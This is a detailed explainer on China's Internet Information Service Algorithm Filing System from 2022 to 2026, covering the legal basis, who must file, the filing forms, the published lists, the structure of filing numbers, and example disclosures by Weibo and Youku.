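# China's Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System, 2022–2026

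## What was the algorithm filing system, and who had to use it?

The Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System (互联网信息服务算法备案系统) was a Chinese government website on which companies registered the algorithms behind certain online services, such as news feeds, search engines and image generators. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, opened it on 1 March 2022. On 9 November 2026 the CAC replaced it with a broader platform at the same web address. Companies are still legally required to file, because the regulation that created the requirement is still in force.

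Filing (备案, *beian*) is common in Chinese administration. A company submits prescribed information to an authority, which records it and issues a number that the company must display publicly. The CAC's own website displays one at the foot of the page, under an older scheme for websites in general. A filing is formally less than a licence, though observers disagree about how much less it is in practice. For algorithms, the CAC shares the work with the cyberspace administrations of China's provinces, autonomous regions and directly governed municipalities (the provincial offices). According to China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022), providers could fill in their filings and check their progress on the website, and ordinary users could look up filed information.

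### Where the duty came from

On 27 August 2021 the CAC published a draft regulation on recommendation algorithms and asked for comments by 26 September. The draft already contained the filing duty and already named the website on which providers would carry it out, as the bilingual text in DigiChina's *Translation* (2021) shows. (DigiChina is a Stanford University project that translates Chinese technology policy.)

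On 17 September, while the comment period was still open, nine agencies, including the CAC, the Communist Party's Central Propaganda Department and the Ministry of Public Security, signed guiding opinions on algorithm governance. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported them twelve days later in *China to tighten regulation of algorithms related to internet information services* (2021). Guiding opinions set goals for officials, and these laid out a three-year programme that included filing, risk monitoring, security assessment, ethics review and the punishment of violations. Under point 9, as translated in Tai and Creemers's *Translation* (2021), officials were to establish filing systems, "clarify the scope of algorithm filing", help providers through the process and publish the results. The draft that provided for a filing system had come out three weeks before the opinions were signed,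 so officials were presumably working on both texts at once.

The CAC approved the final regulation at an internal meeting on 16 November 2021. It issued the text on 31 December jointly with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Public Security and the national market regulator. The CAC announced the regulation on 4 January 2022 (Xinhua, *China to implement new regulation on algorithm recommendation services*, 2022), and it took effect on the day the website opened. Its full name is the Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (the 2022 Provisions), and the standard English version is Toner, Creemers and Webster's *Translation* (2022).

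The filing requirements changed little between the draft and the final text. Article 20 of the draft and Article 24 of the 2022 Provisions use the same words to describe which providers must file. They also require the same items, including the provider's name, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and a short text for publication. Any attempt to clarify the scope of filing between the two versions, as the guiding opinions had asked, did not change the wording. The changes were to the timetable and the fines.

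| | Draft, August 2021 | 2022 Provisions |
|---|---|---|
| New service | File within 10 working days of the start | File within 10 working days of the start |
| Change to filed information | Update within 5 working days | Update within 10 working days |
| End of service | Cancel the filing 30 working days before the end | Cancel the filing within 20 working days after the end |
| Fine for failing to file | 5,000 to 30,000 yuan | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |

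The entry for the draft's rule on ending a service follows the Chinese text, which sets the deadline at 30 working days before the closure (终止服务三十个工作日前). DigiChina's English translation mistakenly counts the 30 days from the closure. The draft would have given the CAC about six weeks' notice of a closure, whereas under the final text it may learn of one only afterwards.

In both versions, authorities first warn or publicly criticize the provider and order it to correct the problem. They fine it only if it refuses or the circumstances are grave. The draft, oddly, also listed cancellation of the filing among the penalties for a provider that had never filed. In the 2022 Provisions, failure to file falls under the general penalties of Article 31. Authorities cancel a filing if the provider obtained it through concealment or false material, closed its service without cancelling the filing, or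 lost its business licence or website for grave violations.

The first deadline counts from the day the service starts, so under a literal reading of Article 24, a provider can launch and file up to two weeks later. Whether the CAC allows this in practice is disputed.

### Five types of algorithm

In ordinary English a recommendation algorithm is the thing that suggests the next video. The Chinese legal term is a good deal wider. Article 2 of the 2022 Provisions applies to anyone who uses "algorithmic recommendation technology" to provide internet information services in mainland China, and it defines that technology through five types:

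- Generative or synthetic (生成合成类). The algorithm makes content, as in an app that dubs a video with an artificial voice.
- Personalized recommendation (个性化推送类). The algorithm chooses content for one particular user. The CAC's list of filed algorithms from August 2022, *境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月）* (2022), has an example from NetEase News, an app that sends news alerts to a phone on the basis of the user's past clicks and the tags attached to that user.
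- Ranking and selection (排序精选类). The algorithm puts items in order or picks out highlights. The "hot search" list of trending topics on the front page of a social media app is the familiar case.
- Search filter (检索过滤类). The algorithm finds what matches a query. The same list has the search engine 360 Search under this heading.
- Dispatching and decision-making (调度决策类). The algorithm allocates tasks or resources, for instance when a delivery platform decides which courier gets which order.

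These categories cover much ordinary commerce. Trivium China's *CAC launches algorithm registration system* (2022), a briefing from the day the rules took effect, mentions targeted advertising and tailored product search among the uses covered. The definition ends with "and other such algorithmic technologies", so the regulation could cover a sixth kind without an amendment.

One product can contain several of these types, and each algorithm gets its own filing. In the August 2022 list, NetEase's news app has two entries with separate filing numbers, one for the alert algorithm and one for a search algorithm.

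### The test for who must file

A company that uses one of the five types of algorithm is subject to the 2022 Provisions, but it does not necessarily have to file. Some duties apply to every provider, such as letting users switch off personalized recommendation and not using their shopping habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. The filing duty in Article 24 applies only to providers of services "with public opinion properties or having social mobilization capabilities", which roughly means services through which people can express views publicly or which can move the public to act.

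The 2022 Provisions do not define that phrase, and the best guide to it is a set of rules the CAC issued in 2018 on security assessments for this class of service. Article 27 of the Provisions requires the providers who must file to also carry out a security assessment "according to relevant State regulations". Article 2 of the 2018 rules, as translated by Creemers (2018) in *Translation*, defines the class to include forums, blogs, microblogs, chat rooms, communication groups, public accounts, short videos, online streaming, information sharing and mini-apps (small programs that run inside a larger app), together with similar services "or corresponding functions". It also includes any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or has the capacity to "incite the public to engage in specific activities".

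The rules clearly cover microblogs and short-video apps, but their application to other services is less clear. On a plain reading of "corresponding functions", a shopping app that adds a chat room or a short-video tab has a function on the list. The catch-all has no minimum number of users and no exemptions, so it could cover almost any service with a comment box, since users can express opinions there. China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media policy, read the 2018 rules as reaching every service that could affect the news cycle, set the public agenda or support collective action. Creemers likewise traced them to the government's concern with destabilizing opinion and mobilization online. That purpose favours a broad reading in doubtful cases.

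The early filings are weak evidence for the same conclusion. The 2018 list does not name search engines, but the operator of 360 Search had filed by August 2022. The CAC may have counted search as a channel that shapes opinion, or the operator, a large company, may have preferred to file rather than argue about whether it had to.

It is harder to say whether delivery dispatch algorithms had to be filed. An algorithm that matches couriers to orders gives nobody a place to speak, and its effect on couriers is hard to describe as "social mobilization". Dispatching is one of the five types in Article 2, but that article defines the scope of the whole regulation, including its protections for workers' pay and rest, so being listed there does not show that an algorithm had to be filed. The text permits, but does not require, a broader reading based on Article 24, whose test applies to the *service*.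 Under that reading, a delivery app with public reviews or group chats might qualify as a whole, including its dispatch algorithm.

Officials have not always stated the test the same way. *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, an undated guide for local companies from the Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau, says that every enterprise or institution in China that uses recommendation algorithms to provide internet information services must file, and omits the words about public opinion and social mobilization. In a comment still visible in the margin of the published file, a reviewer quotes the first paragraph of Article 24, which contains the test, beside this broader sentence. The bureau includes the test a few paragraphs later, when discussing generative AI, so the omission looks more like loose drafting than local policy.

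A city bureau cannot legally widen a regulation that four national agencies issued. But a Guangzhou company deciding whether to file may well consult the guide, and it has little reason to read the regulation narrowly, because an unnecessary filing means some extra paperwork, while failing to make a required one can lead to a fine.

### Deep synthesis and generative AI

Two later regulations required new groups of companies to file on the same website. The first, in force since January 2023, covers deep synthesis (深度合成), the Chinese legal term for technology that generates or alters text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey of China's AI rules by three lawyers at the firm Han Kun, lists short-video platforms, AI dubbing and virtual idols as typical cases. According to the survey, both providers of deep synthesis services and their "technical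 supporters" must complete an algorithm filing if they meet the public opinion or social mobilization test.

This changed little for providers, because the 2022 Provisions already listed generative and synthetic algorithms as the first of their five types. The main addition was technical supporters, companies that supply the technology for someone else's service. A firm that sells a voice-cloning engine to app makers and has no users of its own is hard to fit under Article 24, which covers those who provide services to users. The CAC adapted the filing system to include such firms. According to the Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau, a company filing an algorithm entered either the product that used the algorithm or the way it supplied the technology to others. Technical supporters must display their filing numbers, as providers do.

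The next rules were interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, but not companies that only do research or use a model internally. Article 17 applies the existing algorithm filing procedure to these services. A provider whose service meets the same test must carry out a security assessment, and must then file, update and cancel its algorithm filing under the 2022 Provisions.

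Large models also go through a separate review, which starts at the provincial offices and ends with a different number. The company behind a public chatbot can therefore face two filings, one for the algorithm and one for the model. 解 and colleagues mention only the model filing in their summary of the interim measures, while the Guangzhou guide covers both. A statement that a Chinese chatbot "has been filed" could therefore refer to either filing.

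### The replacement of November 2026

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) announced the end of the algorithm filing system in *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026). From 9 November 2026, filings for generative AI, algorithms, deep synthesis, blockchain services and other new technologies go through one platform, the Internet New Technology and New Application Information Service Filing System (the 2026 platform). The algorithm filing system stopped that day, as did a separate system in which providers of blockchain information services had registered. The CAC said it wanted to make its filing work more standardized and to make filing and looking up filings more convenient for companies and the public. The technology news site IT之家 added in *网信办：互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线，可一体化开展生成式人工智能、算法等备案* (2026) that visitors can search the new platform by provider name, filing name or filing number.

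The CAC did not mention existing accounts, filing numbers already issued or filings still under review in the notice. It gave a telephone number for questions, staffed on weekdays from nine to five. No user guide or transition rule was publicly known by early December 2026, although the platform itself may have one. This matters because companies must show their filing number in their apps and link from there to the published information. Old numbers probably remain valid, since the duty behind them has not changed, but the CAC has not confirmed this.

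Article 24 of the 2022 Provisions requires providers to file through the "Internet information service algorithm filing system", by name. That system no longer exists, and the notice of 9 November does not amend the Provisions. Everyone will very probably treat the 2026 platform as the old system's successor.

The new arrangement is less clear for generative AI. On 20 November, eleven days after the launch, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published its regular update on filed models, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). By the end of October, providers had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services and registrations, a lighter procedure, for 955 applications that call an already filed model. The CAC told providers in the update that they could file or register through their local cyberspace office, and did not mention the 2026 platform. This wording may have been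 carried over from earlier updates, or the local offices may still be the point of entry and use the platform in their own work.

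## What did a provider have to submit?

Article 24 of the 2022 Provisions requires a provider to report six things: its name, the form of its service, the field of application, the algorithm type, a self-assessment report and the content it intends to publicize. In the translation by Toner and colleagues, the list ends with "and other such information", which allowed the CAC to ask for more. The filing system also required companies to name their training datasets, declare their use of personal information, identify the person responsible for algorithm security and describe their internal rules.

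The CAC offered a user manual for download on the site. Sheehan and Du (2022) studied its text and screenshots in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau later listed the four main documents and the order of the forms in its guide for local companies. Most of the remaining detail comes from law firms, which know the forms from filing for clients but have some interest in making the work look demanding.

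| Stage | What the provider entered | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Provider registration | Company details, person responsible for algorithm security | Commitment letter; statement on responsibility for algorithm security |
| Basic algorithm information | Algorithm type | Self-assessment report; content intended to be publicized |
| Detailed algorithm attributes | Training data, personal information, model, strategy, risks | |
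| Products or technical services | Products that use the algorithm, or the way the company supplies it to others | |

### Registering the provider

A company had to register itself and wait for officials to accept the registration before it could file an algorithm. The Guangzhou bureau describes this sequence, as do two lawyers at the firm Han Kun, 解 and 赵 (2023), in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*. The CAC approved registrations manually, according to *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part II)*, the law firm Zhong Lun's guide to filing for AI-generated content. A company that began registering on the day its service launched would therefore have spent part of its ten-working-day filing period waiting for approval.

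Corporate groups also had to decide which company should register. Zhong Lun advised that if several subsidiaries used the same algorithm, the group could choose the one that controlled it. But a different subsidiary might hold the product's ordinary website filing, under the older scheme whose numbers appear at the foot of Chinese web pages. In that case, the company might have to explain how the two subsidiaries were related and why the names did not match.

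*算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* (Liu Tianlong, 2025), a critical study by a law student in Chongqing, lists four things companies had to supply: basic company information, details of the person responsible for algorithm security, a commitment statement, and an account of how the company met its responsibility for algorithm security. All four concern the company rather than a particular algorithm, so they probably belonged to the registration stage. The last two correspond to documents in the Guangzhou guide.

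Neither Liu nor the Guangzhou bureau describes the wording of the commitment letter (算法备案承诺书). To judge by the title, the company vouched for its material and promised to follow the rules. The letter may have added little legally, since Article 33 already penalizes providers that obtain a filing with false material.

Zhong Lun describes the responsibility statement (落实算法安全主体责任基本情况) as a table in which the company named its algorithm security department and set out its internal policies, including those on self-assessment, security monitoring, penalties for violations, emergency response and ethics review. The title repeats a phrase from Article 7 of the 2022 Provisions, which requires every provider, including those that do not have to file, to "fulfil their primary responsibility for algorithmic security" and assign enough specialized staff. For companies that did have to file, the statement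 gave officials a written account of how they met this duty, which could later be held against them. A firm with no security department had to create one, or at least name one, before it could describe its algorithm.

This two-level arrangement seems to have lasted almost until the system closed. In its guide *What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?*, last updated in June 2026, the filing agent Sabio still tells companies to file both for themselves and for individual products.

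### Basic information and the self-assessment report

Once the CAC had accepted the company, the company could describe its algorithm, choosing one of the five types from a menu. By 2023 the menu listed the generative type as "generative or synthetic (deep synthesis)". Lawyers had been debating whether the two terms covered different technologies. Zhong Lun tried to distinguish them by separating face-swapping from the creation of new faces, but concluded that companies did not need to make this distinction when filing. 解 and 赵 likewise thought that the menu had in effect settled the dispute.

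The company also uploaded its self-assessment report (算法安全自评估报告) as a PDF. Sheehan and Du found the upload field in the manual but could not tell from it what the report had to contain, and thought it could be "anything from cursory to comprehensive". Liu mentions that the authorities supplied templates for the filing documents. The headings below, however, come from Zhong Lun and not from an official template, so they may include some of the firm's own advice:

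- the algorithm itself, including its workflow, data, model and "intervention strategies" (presumably the rules by which the company overrides or adjusts the output)
- how the service uses the algorithm
- an assessment of the risks
- the measures to control them
- a conclusion on security

Deep synthesis providers had to add sections on content governance, labelling generated content, debunking rumours and protecting users' rights.

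The meaning of "security" here is less clear. Sheehan and Du suspected that it included control over public expression, because the regulation largely concerns the spread of information and some companies had filed algorithms that detect and dispose of illegal content. They thought it could also include misuse of generative models and adversarial attacks, in which someone feeds a model inputs designed to make it fail. They compared the filings with model cards, the short summaries that some AI developers publish alongside a model. Both describe the training data and the use of sensitive data, but a model card usually reports how well the model performs, often for different demographic groups, whereas the CAC asked about security.

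For the first two years companies had little official guidance on how to carry out such an assessment. Officials published a national standard on assessing machine learning algorithms, GB/T 42888-2023, in August 2023, and it took effect the following March (Pan Kaiwen, 2024, *“算”无遗“策”*). It has a basic and an enhanced level and covers recommendation services. *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平*, a policy paper by Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, gives a slightly late date for the first substantive national requirements, February 2024, when a standards committee issued basic security requirements for generative AI services only. Neither document is compulsory. A company could follow the 2023 standard in writing its report, but Pan presents it as a useful reference, not as a condition of filing.

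The report was also separate from the security assessment that Article 27 requires of the same providers. According to 卢, 李 and colleagues (2023) in *探析生成式 AI 系列（一）*, lawyers at Han Kun asked officials about this in early 2023. The officials treated the two as independent but had not yet set up a way for companies to submit the Article 27 assessment. The lawyers advised companies to carry one out anyway and keep the records.

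The fourth document in the Guangzhou guide was the content intended for publication (拟公示内容), which the provider wrote itself. It had four parts: the algorithm's basic principle, its operating mechanism, the situations in which the company uses it, and its purpose. Zhong Lun notes that the CAC had set no detailed requirements for this text, and the firm advised clients to follow what others in the industry disclosed, without giving away trade secrets. The entries could be very short. Youku, a video platform, states on its public page, *优酷算法推荐服务公示*, that the purpose of its search algorithm is to help users quickly find the videos they want to watch.

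### Training data and other detailed attributes

The most specific questions were on a page for "detailed algorithm attribute information". According to Sheehan and Du, the provider had to name each open-source dataset and each of its own datasets used to train the model, and give the specific source of the data. It also had to state whether the algorithm's inputs included biometric or other personal information. None of these requirements follows from the six items in Article 24. The answers, if accurate, gave the CAC a record of what companies trained their models on.

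The manual also had headings for "algorithm strategy" and "algorithm risk and prevention mechanism", but no screenshots of the corresponding pages. 卢 and colleagues include both headings in their list of detailed attributes, along with algorithm data and the algorithm model, but they do not reproduce the questions either. The risk page presumably overlapped with the self-assessment report, which Zhong Lun says also covered risks and controls.

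Sheehan and Du used the 2022 version of the manual, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) later changed its instructions. Pan notes that by early 2024 the top of the site's home page carried a filing guide for the deep synthesis rules. Zhong Lun's account draws on guidance of this kind, so it is not a reliable guide to what providers had to submit in 2022. There may have been other changes with no public record. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the Chinese technology policy newsletter ChinaTalk, describes procedures that were "poorly formalized and constantly changing", and its sources sometimes contradicted one another. The forms on the 2026 platform may also be different, but the CAC's launch notice did not describe them.

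### Linked products and technical services

At the last stage, the provider linked the algorithm to the products that used it. One filing could cover several products, so a search algorithm used in an app, a website and a mini-app needed only one filing. 卢 and colleagues found that 73% of the products in filings completed by January 2023 were apps, 18% were websites and 9% were mini-apps.

Technical supporters described their service here instead of a product. Zhong Lun adds that a company that was both a provider and a technical supporter had to file as each, even for a single algorithm. An app maker that bought a voice-cloning engine and offered it to the public still had to file as a provider, even if its supplier had already filed. The CAC could therefore receive two descriptions of the same technology, one from the company that built it and one from a company that might know little about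 how it worked.

### Did companies have to hand over source code?

Sheehan and Du found no sign in the manual that filing gave the Chinese government direct access to companies' algorithms or the underlying code, as some early readers of the 2022 Provisions had thought it would. They wrote that further reporting supported their conclusion. The manual omitted some pages, so it is not conclusive on its own. But the law firms' later accounts of the forms do not mention uploading code either, and lawyers would probably not leave such a requirement out of a guide for worried clients.

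Article 28 also requires providers to cooperate with security assessments and inspections and to give "necessary technical, data, etc., support and assistance". Officials could conceivably rely on this to ask for code or a live demonstration, but they would be doing so as part of an inspection, not the filing process.

The separate review of large models requires more than documents. According to the Guangzhou bureau's guide, companies submit test accounts for the model, with and without the added content moderation, along with their lists of blocked keywords, test questions and rules for labelling training data. Provincial offices then test the model themselves. Even for this review, the guide mentions access to a working model but not to its code.

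### A delivery algorithm on the forms

Suppose that a hypothetical food-delivery company decides to file the algorithm that assigns orders to couriers. It is uncertain whether the company had to, but a few companies did file algorithms of this type. 卢 and colleagues report that dispatching made up 1.79% of 223 algorithms in January 2023, or four. Sheehan and Du also mention filings that dealt with harm to migrants working in food delivery.

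The company first registers by naming a manager responsible for algorithm security, signing the commitment letter, and explaining in the responsibility statement which department would act if, for example, a fault sent couriers across a flooded road. It then waits for the CAC to accept the registration.

Next the company selects "dispatching and decision-making" as the type. Its self-assessment report describes how the algorithm estimates cooking and travel times, picks a courier and sets a delivery deadline. Under risks, the company might discuss couriers who speed to meet that deadline, since Article 20 of the 2022 Provisions requires platforms to protect workers' pay and rest. It also writes a few sentences for the public, saying that the algorithm matches orders with nearby couriers to shorten waiting times.

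Under detailed attributes, the company lists its own dataset of past orders and courier routes, and perhaps an open-source road map, with the source of each. It answers yes on personal information because the algorithm uses customers' addresses and couriers' locations. If couriers log in with a face scan, the answer on biometric data depends on whether the dispatch algorithm also uses the scan.

Finally, the company links the algorithm to the customer app, the courier app and any mini-app that relies on it. The restaurant recommendation feature uses a different algorithm, which needs its own filing. If the company had bought its dispatch software from another firm, that firm would not have had to file as a technical supporter, because that category exists only under the deep synthesis rules.

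### The same forms for every algorithm

Liu's main complaint is that the forms required much the same information for every algorithm, whatever its risk. In Liu's view, the requirements for the self-assessment and the internal rules were generic, and the individual entries were superficial. The authorities also did not warn companies where an answer might conflict with the protection of sensitive personal information or trade secrets. By Liu's account, the delivery company above would fill in the same fields as a small shop with a product search box, if both had to file.

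Liu proposes that the authorities weigh an algorithm's risk, its effect on the public interest, how well it can be explained, and the company's ability to comply. High-risk algorithms would have to be filed, while those with little public impact would not. Algorithms that nobody can properly explain would need a licence in advance. This licensing proposal is much more drastic than the complaint. Sheehan and Du point out that even the developers of deep learning systems struggle to explain particular outputs, so the proposal, read strictly, would require many ordinary recommendation feeds to be licensed rather than filed.

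As far as is known, the CAC has not publicly answered Liu, but the requirements were not entirely uniform. Deep synthesis providers had to write extra sections, and large models go through the heavier review with test accounts. These differences depend on the type of technology and only loosely on the risk. A harmless cartoon filter and a convincing voice-cloning service both counted as deep synthesis, and the rules made no similar distinction between large and small news feeds.

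A better defence is that the CAC had to collect basic information before it could sort algorithms by risk. Article 23 of the 2022 Provisions calls for a graded system based on, among other things, a service's influence on public opinion, its number of users and the importance of its data. Pan describes filing as a step towards that system, and Sheehan and Du had argued in 2022 that even a register with little detail would show the CAC where to ask for more. That was a fair reason for simple forms in the first year, but it is a less convincing answer to Liu, who was writing three years after the system opened, when the CAC had well over a thousand filings to base the grades on.

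## What was published, and what stayed confidential?

The CAC published lists of accepted algorithms on its website, and the filing system had a public entry for each algorithm, which Sheehan and Du describe as usually a single page with six short answers. The rest of each filing went only to the authorities.

| Information in the filing | Where the public could read it |
|---|---|
| Algorithm name, type, provider, product, main use, filing number | The CAC's lists |
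| Basic principles, operating mechanism, application scenario, purpose | The algorithm's page on the filing system |
| Self-assessment report | Nowhere |
| Names and sources of training datasets, answers about personal information | Nowhere |
| Internal security arrangements | Nowhere |

No article of the 2022 Provisions fully specifies which parts of a filing are published and which stay confidential. Article 24 comes closest. It lists the "content intended to be publicized" as a separate item, which suggests that the authorities would keep the other material confidential. Article 25 requires the authorities to publish a filing once they accept it, but does not specify which fields.

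Article 16 requires every provider, including those that do not have to file, to publicize the basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms of its recommendation service "in a suitable manner" (translation by Toner and colleagues). The filing system's headings used similar wording, so a company could probably use one text for both duties. Article 26 also requires a company that has filed to display its filing number in a clear position on its website or app, with a link to the published information. Breaking either article can lead to the same penalties as failing to file.

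Article 29 of the 2022 Provisions bars organizations and staff who take part in security assessment, supervision and inspection from disclosing the personal information or commercial secrets they learn. The article does not mention filing, but filing belongs to the chapter on "Supervision and Management", so Article 29 probably binds officials who read self-assessment reports. The penalties in the Provisions apply only to providers, so the authorities would have to use another law to punish an official who leaked a report.

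### The first list

On 12 August 2022, more than five months after the filing system opened, the CAC published its first list, which contained 30 algorithms. The law firm Linklaters counted 24 companies behind them, and 37 apps, 11 websites and 4 mini-apps that used them. The company count treats each legal entity separately, so Tmall, Taobao, DingTalk, Cainiao and Youku count as five of the 24, although all belonged to Alibaba.

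Seventeen of the algorithms made personalized recommendations. Four were search filters, four were ranking algorithms and three were dispatching algorithms. The remaining two were of the generative or synthetic type: Kuaishou's tool for restyling users' photos and videos, and the speech-to-text function in DingTalk, a workplace app.

Based on the legal test for who must file, Linklaters had expected the list to contain mainly news and other content services, and was surprised to find job advertisements, shopping, food delivery and speech-to-text. The firm suggested that companies may have been eager to show that they were complying, or that provincial offices may have been advising them to read the test broadly. The list gives no reason for any filing, so it is consistent with both explanations.

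A company's absence from the list is also hard to interpret, because the CAC listed only the filings it had accepted. A missing company might have been waiting for a decision, or might have concluded that it did not have to file. The technology newsletter Interconnected noticed that the shopping platforms JD and Pinduoduo, the ride-hailing company Didi and the video site Bilibili were absent, although close competitors or similar services had entries. It also thought that Kuaishou and ByteDance were taking different attitudes to regulators, because Kuaishou had filed its video effects and ByteDance had no such entry for Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok.

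Interconnected argued that the CAC had gained access to the algorithms themselves and, through Douyin's filing, effectively had TikTok's algorithm too. Douyin's public entry does not support this. It lists the signals that the algorithm uses, such as clicks, viewing time, likes and comments, which most users could guess. Bloomberg reported, in a story that Caixin republished as *China Peeks Behind the Curtain at Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent* (2022), that the list contained no code and that it was unclear what companies had shown regulators in private. Sheehan and Du later studied the user manual and found no sign that companies had to submit code, which makes Interconnected's claim unlikely.

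### Later lists

The CAC went on to publish three kinds of list, which count different things.

The regulation database Digital Policy Alert records a further list of 39 recommendation algorithms in April 2023. Liu, writing about two years later, counts a total of three such lists. Lawyers at Han Kun had counted 223 filed algorithms in January 2023, so the April list probably brought the total to about 260. No later total for recommendation algorithms is publicly known.

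The deep synthesis lists grew faster. By Liu's count, they contained 940 algorithms after the fifth list, in April 2024. The seventh list added 487 on 5 August 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List*. That brought the total to at least 1,427, not counting the sixth list, and the CAC published more deep synthesis lists afterwards.

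The generative AI figures come from the separate review of large models and the lighter registration of applications, so they cannot be added to the algorithm totals.

| Up to | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The first row comes from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and the second from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*. The August figures come from a news item by the business outlet Yicai, *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and the Cyberspace Administration of China published the October figures itself. Companies completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025.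 The 133 new services in September and October included three that run on phones and one that offers human-like interaction.

### What a filing number contains

Each accepted algorithm received a 21-digit number, preceded by the characters 网信算备 (roughly "CAC algorithm filing"). The CAC is not known to have published a key to these numbers, but those in the August 2022 list follow a clear pattern. The microblogging platform Weibo has two numbers, 110108077222703220015 for its hot-search list and 110108077222702220019 for its recommendations.

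| Digits | Hot search | Recommendation | Probable meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 110108 | 110108 | District |
| 7–13 | 0772227 | 0772227 | Provider |
| 14–15 | 03 | 02 | Algorithm type |
| 16–17 | 22 | 22 | Year |
| 18–20 | 001 | 001 | Serial number |
| 21 | 5 | 9 | Check digit |

The first six digits are the standard government code for Haidian, a district of Beijing. The next seven probably identify the provider, because each of the five companies with more than one entry has the same seven digits in every entry. The type codes run from 01 to 05 in the order Article 2 lists the five types, and all 30 entries fit this pattern.

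The serial number seems to count a provider's filings within one type. Baidu's two search filters are numbered 001 and 002. The parenting app Qinbaobao has only one entry on the list, numbered 002, so its operator had presumably started another filing of the same type that it later withdrew or that the CAC had not accepted.

One rule produces the last digit in all 30 cases. It multiplies the other twenty digits, from right to left, by 2, 4, 8 and 6 in a repeating cycle, and adds the results. The last digit is the one that makes the total end in 1. For Weibo's hot-search number, the sum is 236, so the last digit is 5. The recommendation number has a 2 instead of a 3 in a place where the multiplier is 4, so the sum is 232 and the last digit is 9. Because all the multipliers are even, the last digit is always odd. A check digit like this catches most typing errors, though this one misses a digit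 that is wrong by exactly five.

Youku prints five filing numbers on its public page, and all five pass the same check-digit test. One has "24" in the year position and belongs to an algorithm based on a large language model, so it probably dates from 2024. Youku labels its content-safety algorithm a search filter, but that algorithm's number contains 05, the code for dispatching and decision-making. A misprint is unlikely because the check digit is correct for 05. Youku may have mislabeled the algorithm on its page, or the algorithm's type may have changed. Baidu's similar content-safety algorithm has the search-filter code, 04.

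Chatbot users may also see a second number. In its November 2026 notice, the Cyberspace Administration of China told companies to display, in a prominent place or on the product's details page, which filed or registered generative AI service an app uses, including the model's name and its own filing or registration number.

### Weibo's hot-search formula

Weibo's hot-search ranking can bring a story to national attention. In the August 2022 list, its entry takes up one line: the algorithm ranks topics using data on how users search for, discuss and spread them. The page on the filing system was a little more specific. According to Sheehan and Du, it contained this formula:

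Hot-search score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

Because Weibo adds the three kinds of popularity, a topic can rise through searches even if few people post about it. Weibo then multiplies the sum by the coefficient, so a topic can outrank another that has twice its popularity. For example, a topic with popularity values of 50, 30 and 20 and a coefficient of 1.5 scores 150, while one with values of 100, 60 and 40 and a coefficient of 0.5 scores 100.

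Those values are invented, because Weibo did not publish any. The formula also does not show whether "search popularity" means the number of searches or their growth, or whether Weibo counts over ten minutes or a day. Nor does it show what raises the interaction rate, how far the coefficient can move a topic, or how Weibo treats fake accounts. Without these details, nobody outside the company can recalculate a ranking or show that one is wrong. Sheehan and Du accept that the formula may be accurate, but point out that someone with no knowledge of the algorithm could more or less have guessed it.

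The formula also has no place for human editors, although Article 11 of the 2022 Provisions requires platforms to have a mechanism for manual intervention and to promote "mainstream value orientations", including in hot-search terms. If Weibo follows the rules, it must have some way to change the list by hand. Tencent was more open about this in the same batch of filings. According to its entry in the August 2022 list, Tencent News selects high-quality stories and ranks them through "intervention strategies" (干预策略). Tencent did not explain what the strategies were.

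### Youku's own page

Youku describes five algorithms on its page under the same four headings as the filing system, which suggests that it reused the text from its filings. Some of the descriptions are much more informative than Weibo's formula. For its chart of popular searches, Youku counts all users' searches on the previous calendar day, ranks the terms by number of searches, and displays the top 30. An outsider with access to the search data could check this chart. Youku also makes separate charts for films, television series and animation.

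Youku's description of its personalized recommendation algorithm is less exact but still useful. The algorithm uses gender, age, region, and viewing and search history, and it spaces out similar videos. Youku adds that it may also show people advertising and other content in third-party apps based on their predicted preferences, and explains where in the app's settings users can manage recommendations. The description does not cover how much each type of data counts.

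Youku's content-safety algorithm automatically handles uploads and comments that it classifies as rule-breaking with high confidence, and sends low-confidence cases to human reviewers. The company lists the kinds of content the algorithm looks for, from pornography and fraud to "feudal superstition", but does not publish the confidence threshold or the algorithm's error rate.

Youku explains that its film-finding chatbot uses one model to turn a user's question into a structured query and another to write the answer from the search results. Both are fine-tuned versions of a large language model that the company does not name. It mentions users' queries and an entertainment database as data sources, but does not give the dataset names that the CAC's forms asked for.

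Weibo's and Youku's disclosures differ partly because they cover different subjects, and a chart of yesterday's searches is easy to explain and has little commercial value. But both companies were subject to the same rules, which allowed a formula without units as well as a description that a reader could test.

### Transparency and trade secrets

Sheehan and Du knew that the CAC received more information than was made public, but they found the first published descriptions "almost completely devoid of meaningful detail". Liu blames the rules, which do not list what must be made public and let providers decide most of it. Liu thinks people therefore cannot tell whether an algorithm affects their rights, so they trust it less and have little reason to help oversee it.

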